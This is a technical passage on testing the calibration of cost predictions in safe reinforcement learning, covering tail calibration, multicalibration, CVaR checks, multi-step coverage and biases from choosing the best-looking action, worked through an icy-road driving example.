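Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and ice accounts for 98% of the mean squared gap. How often the worst surface occurs does not affect its coverage, but it does affect how many transitions are needed to measure that coverage.

The last row weights states by harm. Lee and Ren define the miss rate weighted by a non-negative function w as

E[w(x) a(x)] / E[w(x)]

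where a(x) is the miss rate at x. If w is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere, this is the miss rate on ice. An engineer could instead set w(x) to the expected damage from a miss in state x. If a miss on ice does 50 times as much damage as one on dry road, the constant-width model has a weighted miss rate of 34%, compared with the stated 10%. The engineer should choose the weights before seeing the results, since a suitable choice could make almost any uneven model look good or bad.

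Weighting adds no information about ice. With these weights, the 20 icy transitions supply half of the total, so 1,000 transitions give a result about as precise as 77 equally weighted ones.

For cost, the mark should record whether the outcome exceeded an upper bound. To check the stated 95% quantile, an engineer sets Z to 1 if the cost is at or below it, uses 0.95 as the target, and looks only at undercoverage. A test of two-sided coverage can miss errors in that quantile. For the coin-tossing "unfocused forecaster" described earlier, the true ERT for two-sided 90% coverage is zero, but the average gap with marks for the 95% quantile is 0.04. The classifier can detect this gap only if its inputs include the forecast as well as the state.

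### Multicalibration

Multicalibration turns coverage within groups into a formal standard. It requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a large family, and the groups may overlap. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in work on the fairness of algorithms. For a critic that states the probability v of exceeding a cost budget, the requirement is

P(cost exceeds budget | x in G, stated probability = v) = v

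for every group G in the family and every v that the critic uses there. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average stated probability in each group equals the observed frequency. Suppose the true probability is 20% in all icy episodes, and the critic states 10% for half of them and 30% for the rest. The critic is accurate on average on ice, but not calibrated there. For intervals with a fixed stated coverage of 90%, the two conditions coincide, because the stated probability is the same in every case.

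Lee and Ren show that many targets in research on conditional coverage fit this pattern. Each requires the weighted miss rate to be at most α for every function w in some family. A family with one function per surface requires correct coverage on each surface. The family of all non-negative functions requires correct coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee from finite data without further assumptions. The engineer has to choose a family between these extremes.

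Testing a given family requires searching over many groups and applying the corrections described above. Any tolerance should apply to the gap within each group. Some definitions multiply the gap by the group's share of the data, which again hides large gaps in rare groups. On ice, which makes up 2% of the data, the constant-width model's gap of 0.495 would become 0.0099 and pass a tolerance of 0.01.

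Developers can also train a model to meet this standard. For event probabilities, an algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a predicted probability where the average error exceeds a tolerance γ, then shifts those predictions by the average error. If each correction affects at least a share s of the data, it lowers the mean squared error by at least sγ². The mean squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(sγ²) corrections. For s = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 40,000.

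For intervals, quantile regression does something similar in one step. Lee and Ren describe a method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès that builds on this idea. In its simplest form, the half-width of the interval at x is a sum of adjustable terms, one for each group that contains x:

q(x) = Σ β_G, over all groups G that contain x

The β values minimise the total quantile score of the absolute errors at level 1 − α. Raising β_G widens the interval for every case in G, so the share of misses in G is α at the minimum, by the same balancing argument as for the interval score. This holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap. With enough data from the running example, the β values for the groups "all transitions" and "ice" would be 1.645 and 3.62. The half-width on ice is their sum, 5.26, as in the state-dependent model.

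Coverage in these groups is almost guaranteed to be right on the data used for fitting, so the test needs new data. It should also include groups outside the family used in training. A model fitted to have the right coverage on ice and the right coverage at high speed may still have the wrong coverage at high speed on ice. An ERT classifier that receives both variables can detect this failure even if nobody specified the combination.

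## Calibration in the upper tail of cost

Even within a single group of states, a model can predict ordinary outcomes well and extreme ones badly. The extremes matter most for a cost limit because a few high-cost episodes can account for most of the total cost. They lie in the upper tail of the predictive distribution, where even large errors barely change the calibration curve.

Suppose the constant-width model states a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation everywhere. For its 90% interval to be ±1.70, this standard deviation must be 1.70/1.645 = 1.033. Its 99.9% interval is then ±3.40 and should miss one transition in 1,000. It actually misses 0.067% of transitions on dry road and 28.8% on ice, or overall

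0.98 × 0.067% + 0.02 × 28.8% = 0.64%

The model's 99.9% intervals miss more than six times as often as they should, and about nine tenths of the misses are on ice. But coverage is still 99.36%, only 0.54 percentage points too low. The misses are split evenly between the two ends of the quantile calibration curve, which leaves a gap of 0.27 points at each. The curve is never more than 0.4 points from the diagonal.

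The ratio of the miss rates shows the fault much more clearly. In a test of 1,000 independent transitions, a calibrated model has a 2% chance of missing its 99.9% interval four or more times, while the constant-width model has an 88% chance.

Recalibrating all levels with a single map widens the 99.9% interval to ±6.27, which corrects the average miss rate. On ice, the interval still misses 5% of the time, 50 times the stated rate.

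### Why violations alone are a bad test set

Testing the tail only on steps where something went wrong makes correct forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of a violation at each of 10,000 steps, and about 100 of them end in one. Anyone who examines only those 100 steps sees a violation every time, so the correct 1% forecasts look far too low, and a forecaster who always said 99% would look almost perfect.

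*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how checking forecasts only after a catastrophe discredits skilful forecasters, especially when outcomes are hard to predict. Under this practice, the 2015 preprint notes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that exaggerating carries no risk because nobody evaluates the forecast if the predicted extreme event does not happen.

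Interval coverage has the same bias. The state-dependent model in the running example is exactly right on both surfaces. But if an engineer keeps only the transitions with an error above 3, the model's 90% intervals cover 52% of them. A useless model with intervals of ±20 everywhere would cover them all.

The engineer should therefore select test cases by what was known or predicted before the outcome. For example, it is valid to test all transitions on ice, or all episodes to which the critic gave at least a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. A log of incidents is not a valid test set, because it selects cases by their outcomes. Some training methods deliberately oversample costly transitions from stored experience, and those samples are not valid test sets for the same reason.

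### How often costs are extreme, and by how much

Allen and colleagues found a way to examine large outcomes without this bias. They choose a high threshold t and split the tail into two factors:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given Y > t)

A forecast is tail calibrated if it gets both right, meaning how often outcomes exceed the threshold and how far above it they then fall. For the frequency, they calculate the occurrence ratio,

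(number of cases with yᵢ > t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

The sum runs over all cases, including those below the threshold, and gives the number of exceedances the model predicted. The ratio is above 1 if the model predicted too few exceedances and below 1 if it predicted too many.

For the sizes, they use the excess distribution, which is the predictive distribution of y − t given that the outcome exceeds t:

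F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) for x ≥ 0

Each outcome above the threshold then has an excess PIT value,

zᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))

which should be uniform on 0 to 1. Since the forecast is also conditioned on an exceedance, a perfect forecaster passes this test.

For example, suppose a model's stated probabilities of a cost above 50 add up to 20 over 1,000 episodes, and 30 episodes exceed 50. The occurrence ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. If one of these 30 episodes costs 57 and the model's excess distribution is exponential with mean 10, the episode's excess PIT value is 1 − e^(−0.7) = 0.50, so its cost is about the median the model predicted for episodes above 50.

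Allen and colleagues define tail calibration as a limit. The occurrence ratio must approach 1 and the excess PIT values must become uniform as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. In practice, they try several finite thresholds. A higher threshold is closer to the real tail but leaves fewer cases above it.

The table applies the occurrence ratio to the Gaussian constant-width model, with thresholds for the position error in one direction:

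| Threshold | Stated probability | True probability | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.65% | 2.76% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.185% | 0.481% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.0054% | 0.214% | 40 |

The sizes are wrong as well. When the error exceeds 3, it does so by 1.33 on average, while the model predicts 0.30.

A plot can combine the two checks. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows the number of cases with yᵢ > t and zᵢ ≤ u, divided by the predicted number of exceedances. If the predictions are calibrated in the tail, the curve lies on the diagonal. At the lowest possible threshold, it is the ordinary calibration curve. A curve below the diagonal can mean that there were fewer exceedances than predicted, or that they were larger than predicted. To distinguish these cases, Allen and colleagues also plot the occurrence ratio against the threshold and, separately, the excess PIT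 values. If the excess PIT values cluster near 1, the predicted tail is too light.

### Why both checks are necessary

Allen and colleagues devised a "misinformed forecaster" who passes the first check but fails the second. The outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case. The forecaster states an exponential distribution too, but draws its rate independently of the true rate, from the same distribution. Averaged over all cases, the stated probability of exceeding any threshold therefore equals the true probability.

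Suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4. The probability of an outcome above 10 is then 0.67%, which is also the average probability the forecaster states. Outcomes this large occur mostly when the true rate is low, so they exceed 10 by 4.67 on average. Because the forecaster's rate is unrelated to the true one, the average stated excess is 1.33. 21% of the excesses fall below the stated median excess, and this share tends to zero as the threshold rises.

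The opposite failure occurs when a model gets every probability in the tail wrong by the same factor. Its excess distribution is still correct, but its occurrence ratio can be arbitrarily wrong.

A flat PIT histogram also does not guarantee calibration in the tail. In another example from Allen and colleagues, the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts, a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2. The PIT values are exactly uniform, but the average forecast probability of an outcome above 0.99 is 25.5%, when the true probability is 1%.

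Auto-calibration implies tail calibration. The constant-width model recalibrated at all levels can therefore pass both checks and still greatly understate large errors on ice. The checks need to be repeated within groups, as Allen and colleagues do by sorting cases into bins by what was known beforehand.

### A test on rainfall forecasts

Allen and colleagues applied their method to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow for 112 stations in central Europe. Each forecast began as a set of 51 simulations by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Such a set gives no probability to values above its highest one. An agent that predicts cost by simulating a few dozen episodes likewise gives no probability to costs above the highest it simulated.

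The study compared raw precipitation simulations with a smoothed version and two corrected versions. Both corrections used past data to adjust the forecasts' centre and spread. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of precipitation.

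| Forecast | Calibration overall | Calibration in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Raw simulations | Too narrow and biased upwards | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed simulations | Worse than raw | Better than raw |
| Corrected, logistic | Much better than raw | Poor, tail too light |
| Corrected, extreme value | Good | Good |

The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better than the extreme value version's, so choosing between them by this score would have selected the forecast with the worse tail.

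The rating "good" is a judgement from the plots. In formal tests, the extreme value version failed the check on sizes at 5 and 10 millimetres. It passed at 15 millimetres, where its occurrence ratio was borderline (p = 0.04). The other versions failed both tests at 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values practically zero. The tests assume independent cases, but a storm affects many stations at once, so the evidence is weaker than these p-values indicate.

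### Proper scores and the far tail

The result for the logistic forecast reflects a general limit of proper scores. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, so the score cannot reliably distinguish that forecast from the true distribution.

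The idea is to mix the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution H that has a heavier tail:

F = (1 − λ)G + λH

Far enough into the upper tail, nearly all of F's probability comes from H, so F has the wrong tail for every λ above zero. But the extra penalty tends to zero as λ shrinks. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty rises by at most −log(1 − λ), because the density of F is at least 1 − λ times that of G. With λ = 0.001, that bound is about 0.001, whatever H is.

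The CRPS is equally insensitive to a tail that is too light, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose an episode's cost is exponential with mean 10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and equals 1,000 in the remaining case. A perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 5.98. A forecast that omits the 1,000-cost case scores only 0.001 worse, although that case accounts for 9% of the average cost.

The logarithmic score penalizes this omission heavily, with a penalty of 102 for a single catastrophe, but only if one occurs during the test. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none.

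Using several scores together does not solve the problem. Allen and colleagues proved that if a collection of proper scores could separate every heavier-tailed forecast from the truth by a fixed margin, its penalty for stating too light a tail would be unbounded. Such a collection would therefore not help rank two imperfect forecasts.

#### Scores weighted towards the tail

Threshold-weighted scores are a partial remedy. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above t:

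∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, over x ≥ t

The censored likelihood score similarly adapts the logarithmic score to the upper tail. It equals −log f(y) for an outcome y above the threshold t and −log F(t) for any outcome below it. Both scores are proper and use every case, so a forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating the danger. Neither score depends on the shape of the forecast below the threshold.

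In the running example, the constant-width model's CRPS is 1% higher than the state-dependent model's. With a threshold of 3, the gap grows to about 10%, but this comparison depends on little data because only about five errors in 1,000 exceed 3. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* also warns that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples, even with a suitable score.

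Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also covers weighted scores. In the example with catastrophes, a threshold of 100 raises the relative gap from 0.02% to just 0.1%. Weighting helps compare models at moderately high costs that appear in the data, but it helps little in the far tail.

### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested whether a different training objective could improve calibration in the tail. They predicted wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and set the tail threshold at 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They used a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a truncated Gaussian, and a generative network that outputs samples. All three were poorly calibrated in the tail when trained on the CRPS alone.

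They also trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random starting point and data order. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and similar PIT curves, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. If an engineer trains one network and checks only its average score, its calibration in the tail therefore depends largely on chance.

Wessel and colleagues then added one of two terms to the CRPS. The first was a direct measure of tail calibration error. It multiplies the sorted excess PIT values by the occurrence ratio and averages their distance from the evenly spaced values that a calibrated model would produce. The other term was the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table gives the changes on new data, averaged over 100 networks for the last two types:

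| Model | Added term | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail calibration error | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail calibration error | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail calibration error | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
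| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The linear model's overall error rose by 187%, but from a small base, and its tail error fell by more in absolute terms. The threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, since it roughly halved the tail error for all three models and barely worsened the average score.

Penalising overall calibration error can worsen calibration in the tail. For the neural network, it reduced the overall error by 41% but increased the tail error by 59%. Penalising only the excess PIT values made them more uniform but severely worsened every other measure, because the model could then mispredict how often the threshold would be exceeded. The threshold was fairly low for an extreme event, and Wessel and colleagues explain that there were too few data to test a higher one.

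### Checking a predicted CVaR

Some cost critics summarize the tail in one number, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst share α of cases it is

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, over u from 1 − α to 1

or in words the average of the quantiles above level 1 − α. For a Gaussian and the worst 10%, it equals μ + 1.755σ. Conventions differ, and Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, would label the same quantity by its confidence level of 0.9.

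If a critic outputs quantiles, the average of the highest ones gives the CVaR. A typical critic with 16 evenly spaced quantiles has its highest at the 96.9% level, so it has no separate estimate for the worst 1%. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, instead train a network that accepts any level as an input, and average its output over random levels in the tail. They prove that if the root mean squared error of the quantiles is δ, the error of the CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes is at most δ/√α. This is 3.2δ for the worst 10% and 10δ for the worst 1%. Because δ depends on the true quantiles, which are unknown, the bound doesn't replace a test.

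Hou and colleagues train five critics to predict expected cost, and penalise actions on which the five disagree. They stress that this penalty is not the probability of a tail event. For an action with a 95% chance of zero cost and a 5% chance of a cost of 100, all five critics could correctly predict an expected cost of 5, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

To test a stated CVaR, the engineer also needs the stated quantile q at level 1 − α. For each case with realized cost C, calculate

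k = q + max(C − q, 0)/α

If the quantiles are right, the average of k equals the true CVaR averaged over the cases. Wrong quantiles can only raise the average of k. So if it is well below the stated CVaR, the critic overstates the tail. If it is well above, either the stated CVaR is too low or the quantiles are wrong, and counting how often costs exceed q helps to distinguish the two. The calculation uses every episode, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

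Suppose a critic predicts a 90% quantile of 40 and a CVaR of 60 in each of 100 episodes. Ten episodes cost more than 40, as expected, and their average cost is 85. The average of k is 40 + 0.1 × 45/0.1 = 85, so the critic's CVaR appears to be 25 too low.

This estimate depends on ten episodes. If the excesses over 40 are roughly exponential, its standard error is about

45 × √(1.9/10) = 20

and the shortfall of 25 could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 would take about 1,500 episodes. For the worst 1%, a similar spread of excesses would require more than ten times as many. The same scarcity affects training, as Hou and colleagues point out, because updates based on sampled tail costs become noisier as the tail gets smaller.

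Clipping costs at the budget makes calibration in the upper tail even harder to measure. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) clips costs deliberately, so that every violation counts the same, and compares the clipped costs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. Clipped costs can still show how often episodes exceed the budget, but not by how much.

Another mistake is to compare predictions for individual states with the CVaR of all episodes pooled together. Suppose 90% of episodes start in an easy state and always cost 0, and the rest start in a hard state and always cost 100. A perfect critic predicts a CVaR of 0 for the easy state and 100 for the hard one, so its predictions average 10 across episodes. The CVaR over the worst 10% of the pooled episodes is 100, so the critic appears to understate the tail tenfold even though all its predictions are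 exact.

### Mean cost within budget, tail far above it

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the upper tail of realized cost in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Each episode had up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and calculated the CVaR from the ten episodes with the highest cost.

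On PointGoal1, in which a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, within the budget. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 139, more than five times the budget. Both figures are averages over three training runs, so they do not show that any single policy had both a mean cost within the budget and a worst tenth above it. The CPO policies also did poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 were above the budget.

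Since costs can't be negative, the mean is at least α times the CVaR. A mean of 25 therefore guarantees only that the worst tenth averages no more than 250. The same relation gives the share of all cost that came from the worst tenth of episodes, which the last column shows for some of their results:

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Share of cost from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
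| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 95% |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | About 100% |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 308 | 597 | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 0 | 0 | – |

The Lagrangian algorithms subtract a penalty for mean cost from the reward. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own controller, uses critics that predict quantiles of the cost and penalises the average of the highest quarter. On PointPush1, where the robot pushes an object, nearly all of its cost still came from the worst tenth of episodes. Every run met the tail limit on three of the four locomotion tasks, where the only cost is for moving too fast. None of the four navigation tasks had every run meet the limit.

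Tetteh and Fleming also tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks, including one with a 32-quantile cost critic. As the penalties grew on PointGoal1, the robots stopped making progress, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. This doesn't establish that the critics' predictions were wrong. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, in which case even training with a perfect critic might not produce a policy that is both safe and useful.

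### Comparing a critic with realized costs

These figures describe the costs that policies incurred but don't compare them with what a critic predicted, so none of them measures a critic's calibration. CPO limits only the mean cost, so its figure of 139 would be consistent with a critic that predicted the tail perfectly.

The critics and the evaluation also measure cost differently. The critics predict discounted cost from a given state and action, so a cost k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The evaluation adds up all costs in an episode without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the value used for OQ-SAC, a steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted total from the start is only 2.5. A cost 500 steps ahead has a weight of less than 1%, so comparing a critic's CVaR with the episode budget would make almost any policy look safe.

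For a valid test, the engineer records the critic's quantiles at a state and action, runs the policy that the critic describes, and adds up the later costs using the critic's discount. The PIT, the occurrence ratio and the CVaR check then apply as usual. Totals from neighbouring steps share most of their costs, so it is safest to use one starting point per episode, or at least to calculate the margins of error over whole episodes.

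Such tests of the upper tail appear to be rare. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) comes close, comparing the outputs of cost critics with the costs recorded in evaluation runs on five navigation tasks. The critics underestimated cost early in training, when the policies also exceeded the cost limit. The bias of the paper's own method then converged to zero, while the critics of the other methods remained too conservative or were unstable. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores.

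They measured bias in the average, which can be zero even when the tail is wrong. A critic that predicts a cost of 10 with certainty has no bias if the cost is 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest, but its CVaR for the worst tenth is 10 instead of 100. Keswani and colleagues adjust the strength of the safety penalty using the CVaR of recent episodes, so errors in the critic do not affect this adjustment. The policy itself still learns from the critic's CVaR.

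## Long horizons and a policy that changes the data

A planner usually simulates the vehicle ten or a hundred steps ahead and adds up the costs. Its predictions can have correct coverage at each step and still be wrong about the sequence as a whole. Suppose ten successive 90% intervals each cover their outcomes in 90% of drives. If the misses are independent, all ten intervals hold in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. If the misses always coincide, all ten hold in 90% of drives. If no drive contains more than one miss, the ten never all hold, because each interval fails in a different tenth of the drives.

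Totals also depend on how errors at different steps are related. If ten errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and any two of them have correlation ρ, their sum has a standard deviation of

√(10 + 90ρ)

The sum of ten one-step errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 3.2 if the errors are independent and 10 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of errors raises it from 3.2 to 4.4. The dynamics can also magnify or damp earlier errors. With independent errors, the standard deviation is 5.2 if each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1, and 2.2 if each step multiplies it by 0.9.

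In the running example, the recalibrated constant-width model predicts the same mixture of dry and icy errors at every step. If a simulation draws ten errors independently from this mixture, their total falls beyond ±15 in 0.019% of runs. But a vehicle on ice usually stays on ice. If the surface stays the same for all ten steps, the figure is 0.28%, about 14 times as high. The standard deviation of the total is 3.4 in both cases, so checking the variance would not reveal the difference.

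*The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses two coins to show that predictions can be the same for one flip but different for two. For example, one coin could be fair, while the other has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. The chance of heads on one flip is 50% for both, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that in several simple problems, including sequential ones, good decisions require accurate joint predictions, not just accurate predictions of single outcomes.

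### Redrawing the ensemble member or keeping it

An ensemble's one-step predictions don't determine how its errors are related over time, so the simulation method has to assume a relationship. Chua and colleagues describe two ways to simulate many possible futures, called particles. In TS1, an ensemble member is chosen at random for each particle at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member throughout.

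Suppose the members disagree about how far the vehicle slides per step, with a standard deviation of 1, and each member adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a member that predicts a long slide does so at every step. The one-step variance is 2 with either method. After ten steps the variances are

TS1: 10 × (1 + 1) = 20

TS∞: 10 × 1 + 10² × 1 = 110

so the standard deviations are 4.5 and 10.5. Keeping the member fixed is right if the unknown quantity is a constant, such as the grip of the tyres. Redrawing it is right if the model's errors change unpredictably from step to step. No test of one-step predictions can show which assumption is better.

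### Calibration measured over many steps

*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) compared ways of carrying uncertainty forward on five simulated systems, including a predator-prey model, each with three levels of measurement noise. Its calibration error is Kuleshov and colleagues' sum of squared gaps, calculated for nine central intervals from 10% to 90%. The last column converts the average error into a typical gap per interval.

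| Method | What it passes to the next step | Average calibration error | Typical gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The mean prediction only | 0.21 | 15 |
| Moment matching | Samples from a single Gaussian, fitted to all members at each step | 0.68 | 27 |
| Trajectory sampling | Samples from the predicted distribution | 0.075 | 9 |
| HopCast | A single predicted state | 0.046 | 7 |

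Moment matching gave intervals that were far too narrow, probably in part because refitting a Gaussian at every step discards the correlation between an ensemble member's successive errors. HopCast looks up the errors its predictor made in past cases with a similar starting state, current state and time step, rather than carrying uncertainty forward. Its advantage was uneven, and on one system with medium noise its calibration error was 0.32, compared with 0.051 for trajectory sampling. These scores also pool the time steps, so intervals that are too narrow early and too wide later can cancel out. Reporting coverage separately for each horizon is safer.

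Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble that simulates a four-legged robot. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain 68% of outcomes. With the ensemble's spread as the standard deviation, the interval contained 16% at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times as large over 100 steps and 42 times as large over 368.

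The required factor grows because the published code feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them, so after 100 steps their spread still reflects only their disagreement about a single step from one shared history. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33%. This change did not fix the one-step fault, which may arise partly because the ensemble's five members share 89% of their parameters. Predictions with more spread did tend to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between spread and error over 100 steps.

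Rescaling with a separate factor for each horizon brought the coverage of the one-standard-deviation intervals close to 68%. Intervals twice as wide still covered only 84% of outcomes over 100 steps, instead of 95%, because the errors had heavy tails. On episodes that the models had not seen in training, average coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly the 68% target. But only 72 of 180 checks, each on one part of the data at one horizon, came within the accepted range. Some of this scatter must be due to chance, since the 10,000 recorded time steps contain only 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps.

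Forecast errors can also make safety estimates based on the forecasts less reliable. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, forecast camera images and pass them to a classifier that estimates whether the vehicle is safe. As forecast errors build up, the images look less like the classifier's training images, and its risk estimates become miscalibrated.

### Covering a whole trajectory

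One can calibrate whole trajectories directly. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, record the largest error in each calibration trajectory and apply split conformal prediction to these maxima. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, all its errors stay within the resulting limit with the stated probability, however they depend on each other. This requires a wider interval than covering each step separately. For ten independent Gaussian errors, 90% joint coverage requires ±2.56 standard deviations at each step instead of ±1.645. Each trajectory counts as one case, so a finite 99% limit requires at least 99 calibration trajectories.

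*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) extends a one-step guarantee to several steps by assuming that the planner corrects any drift from the planned path at every step, so that later errors have the same distribution as the first. This assumption can fail on ice, where the vehicle may not have enough grip to make the correction.

### Realized cost and the critic's own targets

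A cost critic predicts over the longest horizon of all. Comparing it with realized discounted costs, as described earlier, means running the current policy in the real environment. This is expensive, so it is tempting to use the number on which most critics train, the bootstrapped target

c + γQ(s′, a′)

Here c is the recorded cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's own prediction for the next state and the policy's next action. Suppose no recorded drive reached the far end of an ice patch, where a crash costs 100. A critic matches its targets perfectly if it predicts 0 there and everywhere before that point.

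Small disagreements with the target can also hide large errors. Let e be the critic's prediction minus the true expected cost, and r its prediction minus the expected target. Then

e now = r + γ × (average e at the next step)

If r is −0.1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, then e is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, so a critic that is 0.1 below its target everywhere understates the total cost by 10. If r, computed with real next states, were zero for every state and action, the critic's expected cost would be correct. However, a finite data set cannot show that r is zero in states it does not contain.

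In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model for a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing safety filter adapts its threshold using the gap between its critic's value and the bootstrapped target. After the car entered the zone, this gap stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed into an obstacle. Ensemble disagreement also stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision, but the difference between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. This is a single run, but the same failure can occur whenever a critic learns from simulations inside a wrong model, because its values can match their targets and still be wrong about the actual dynamics. For the same reason, rollouts inside a learned dynamics model cannot replace real ones.

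#### Episodes cut short

An episode that stops early has an incomplete total. If no step can cost more than c_max, the missing discounted cost after k recorded steps is at most

γᵏ × c_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the discounted cost missing from a recorded total can be as high as 0.66 when the recording runs for 500 steps after the starting point, and 37 when it runs for 100. Starting points near the end of a recording are therefore of little use. However, if a crash ends the task and no further costs can follow, the recorded total is complete.

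The reason an episode is stopped early also matters. A time limit has nothing to do with the danger ahead, but a human driver takes over because a crash looks likely. Suppose a critic predicts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget for each of 100 episodes, drivers stop ten of them, and none of the other 90 exceeds it. If the engineer drops the ten stopped episodes, the 5% prediction looks too high. But nobody knows how those ten would have ended, so the share of the 100 that would have exceeded the budget without a takeover could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

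#### Data from older policies

Critics usually train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, many of them from earlier policies. An old transition is still a valid test of a one-step dynamics prediction, because the next state depends only on the state and action, but the cost of the rest of an old episode is not a valid test of a critic for the current policy. If the old policy braked late and incurred a cost of 10, while the new one brakes early and incurs 2, a critic that correctly predicts 2 appears to be 8 too low against the old episode.

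### Choosing the lowest prediction

A planner's choice of action can spoil calibration even if the road doesn't change. Suppose a planner compares 50 actions with the same true cost. Each prediction has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 and a correct 90% interval of ±1.645. The planner takes the action with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one with the most negative error, −2.25 on average.

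The chosen action's interval covers the true cost only if none of the 50 errors is below −1.645. Each error has a 95% chance of staying above that value, so the coverage is

0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%

The true cost exceeds the stated 95% quantile in 92% of cases, instead of 5%. Over all 50 actions, coverage is still 90%.

| Actions compared | Average error of the chosen prediction | Coverage of its 90% interval |
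|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | −1.16 | 77% |
| 50 | −2.25 | 7.7% |
| 500 | −3.04 | Practically 0 |

The effect is weaker if the actions' true costs differ. If those costs have a standard deviation of 2, the average error for the action that looks best out of 50 is −1.0. The effect is also weaker if the prediction errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the average error is −0.71 and coverage is about 83%.

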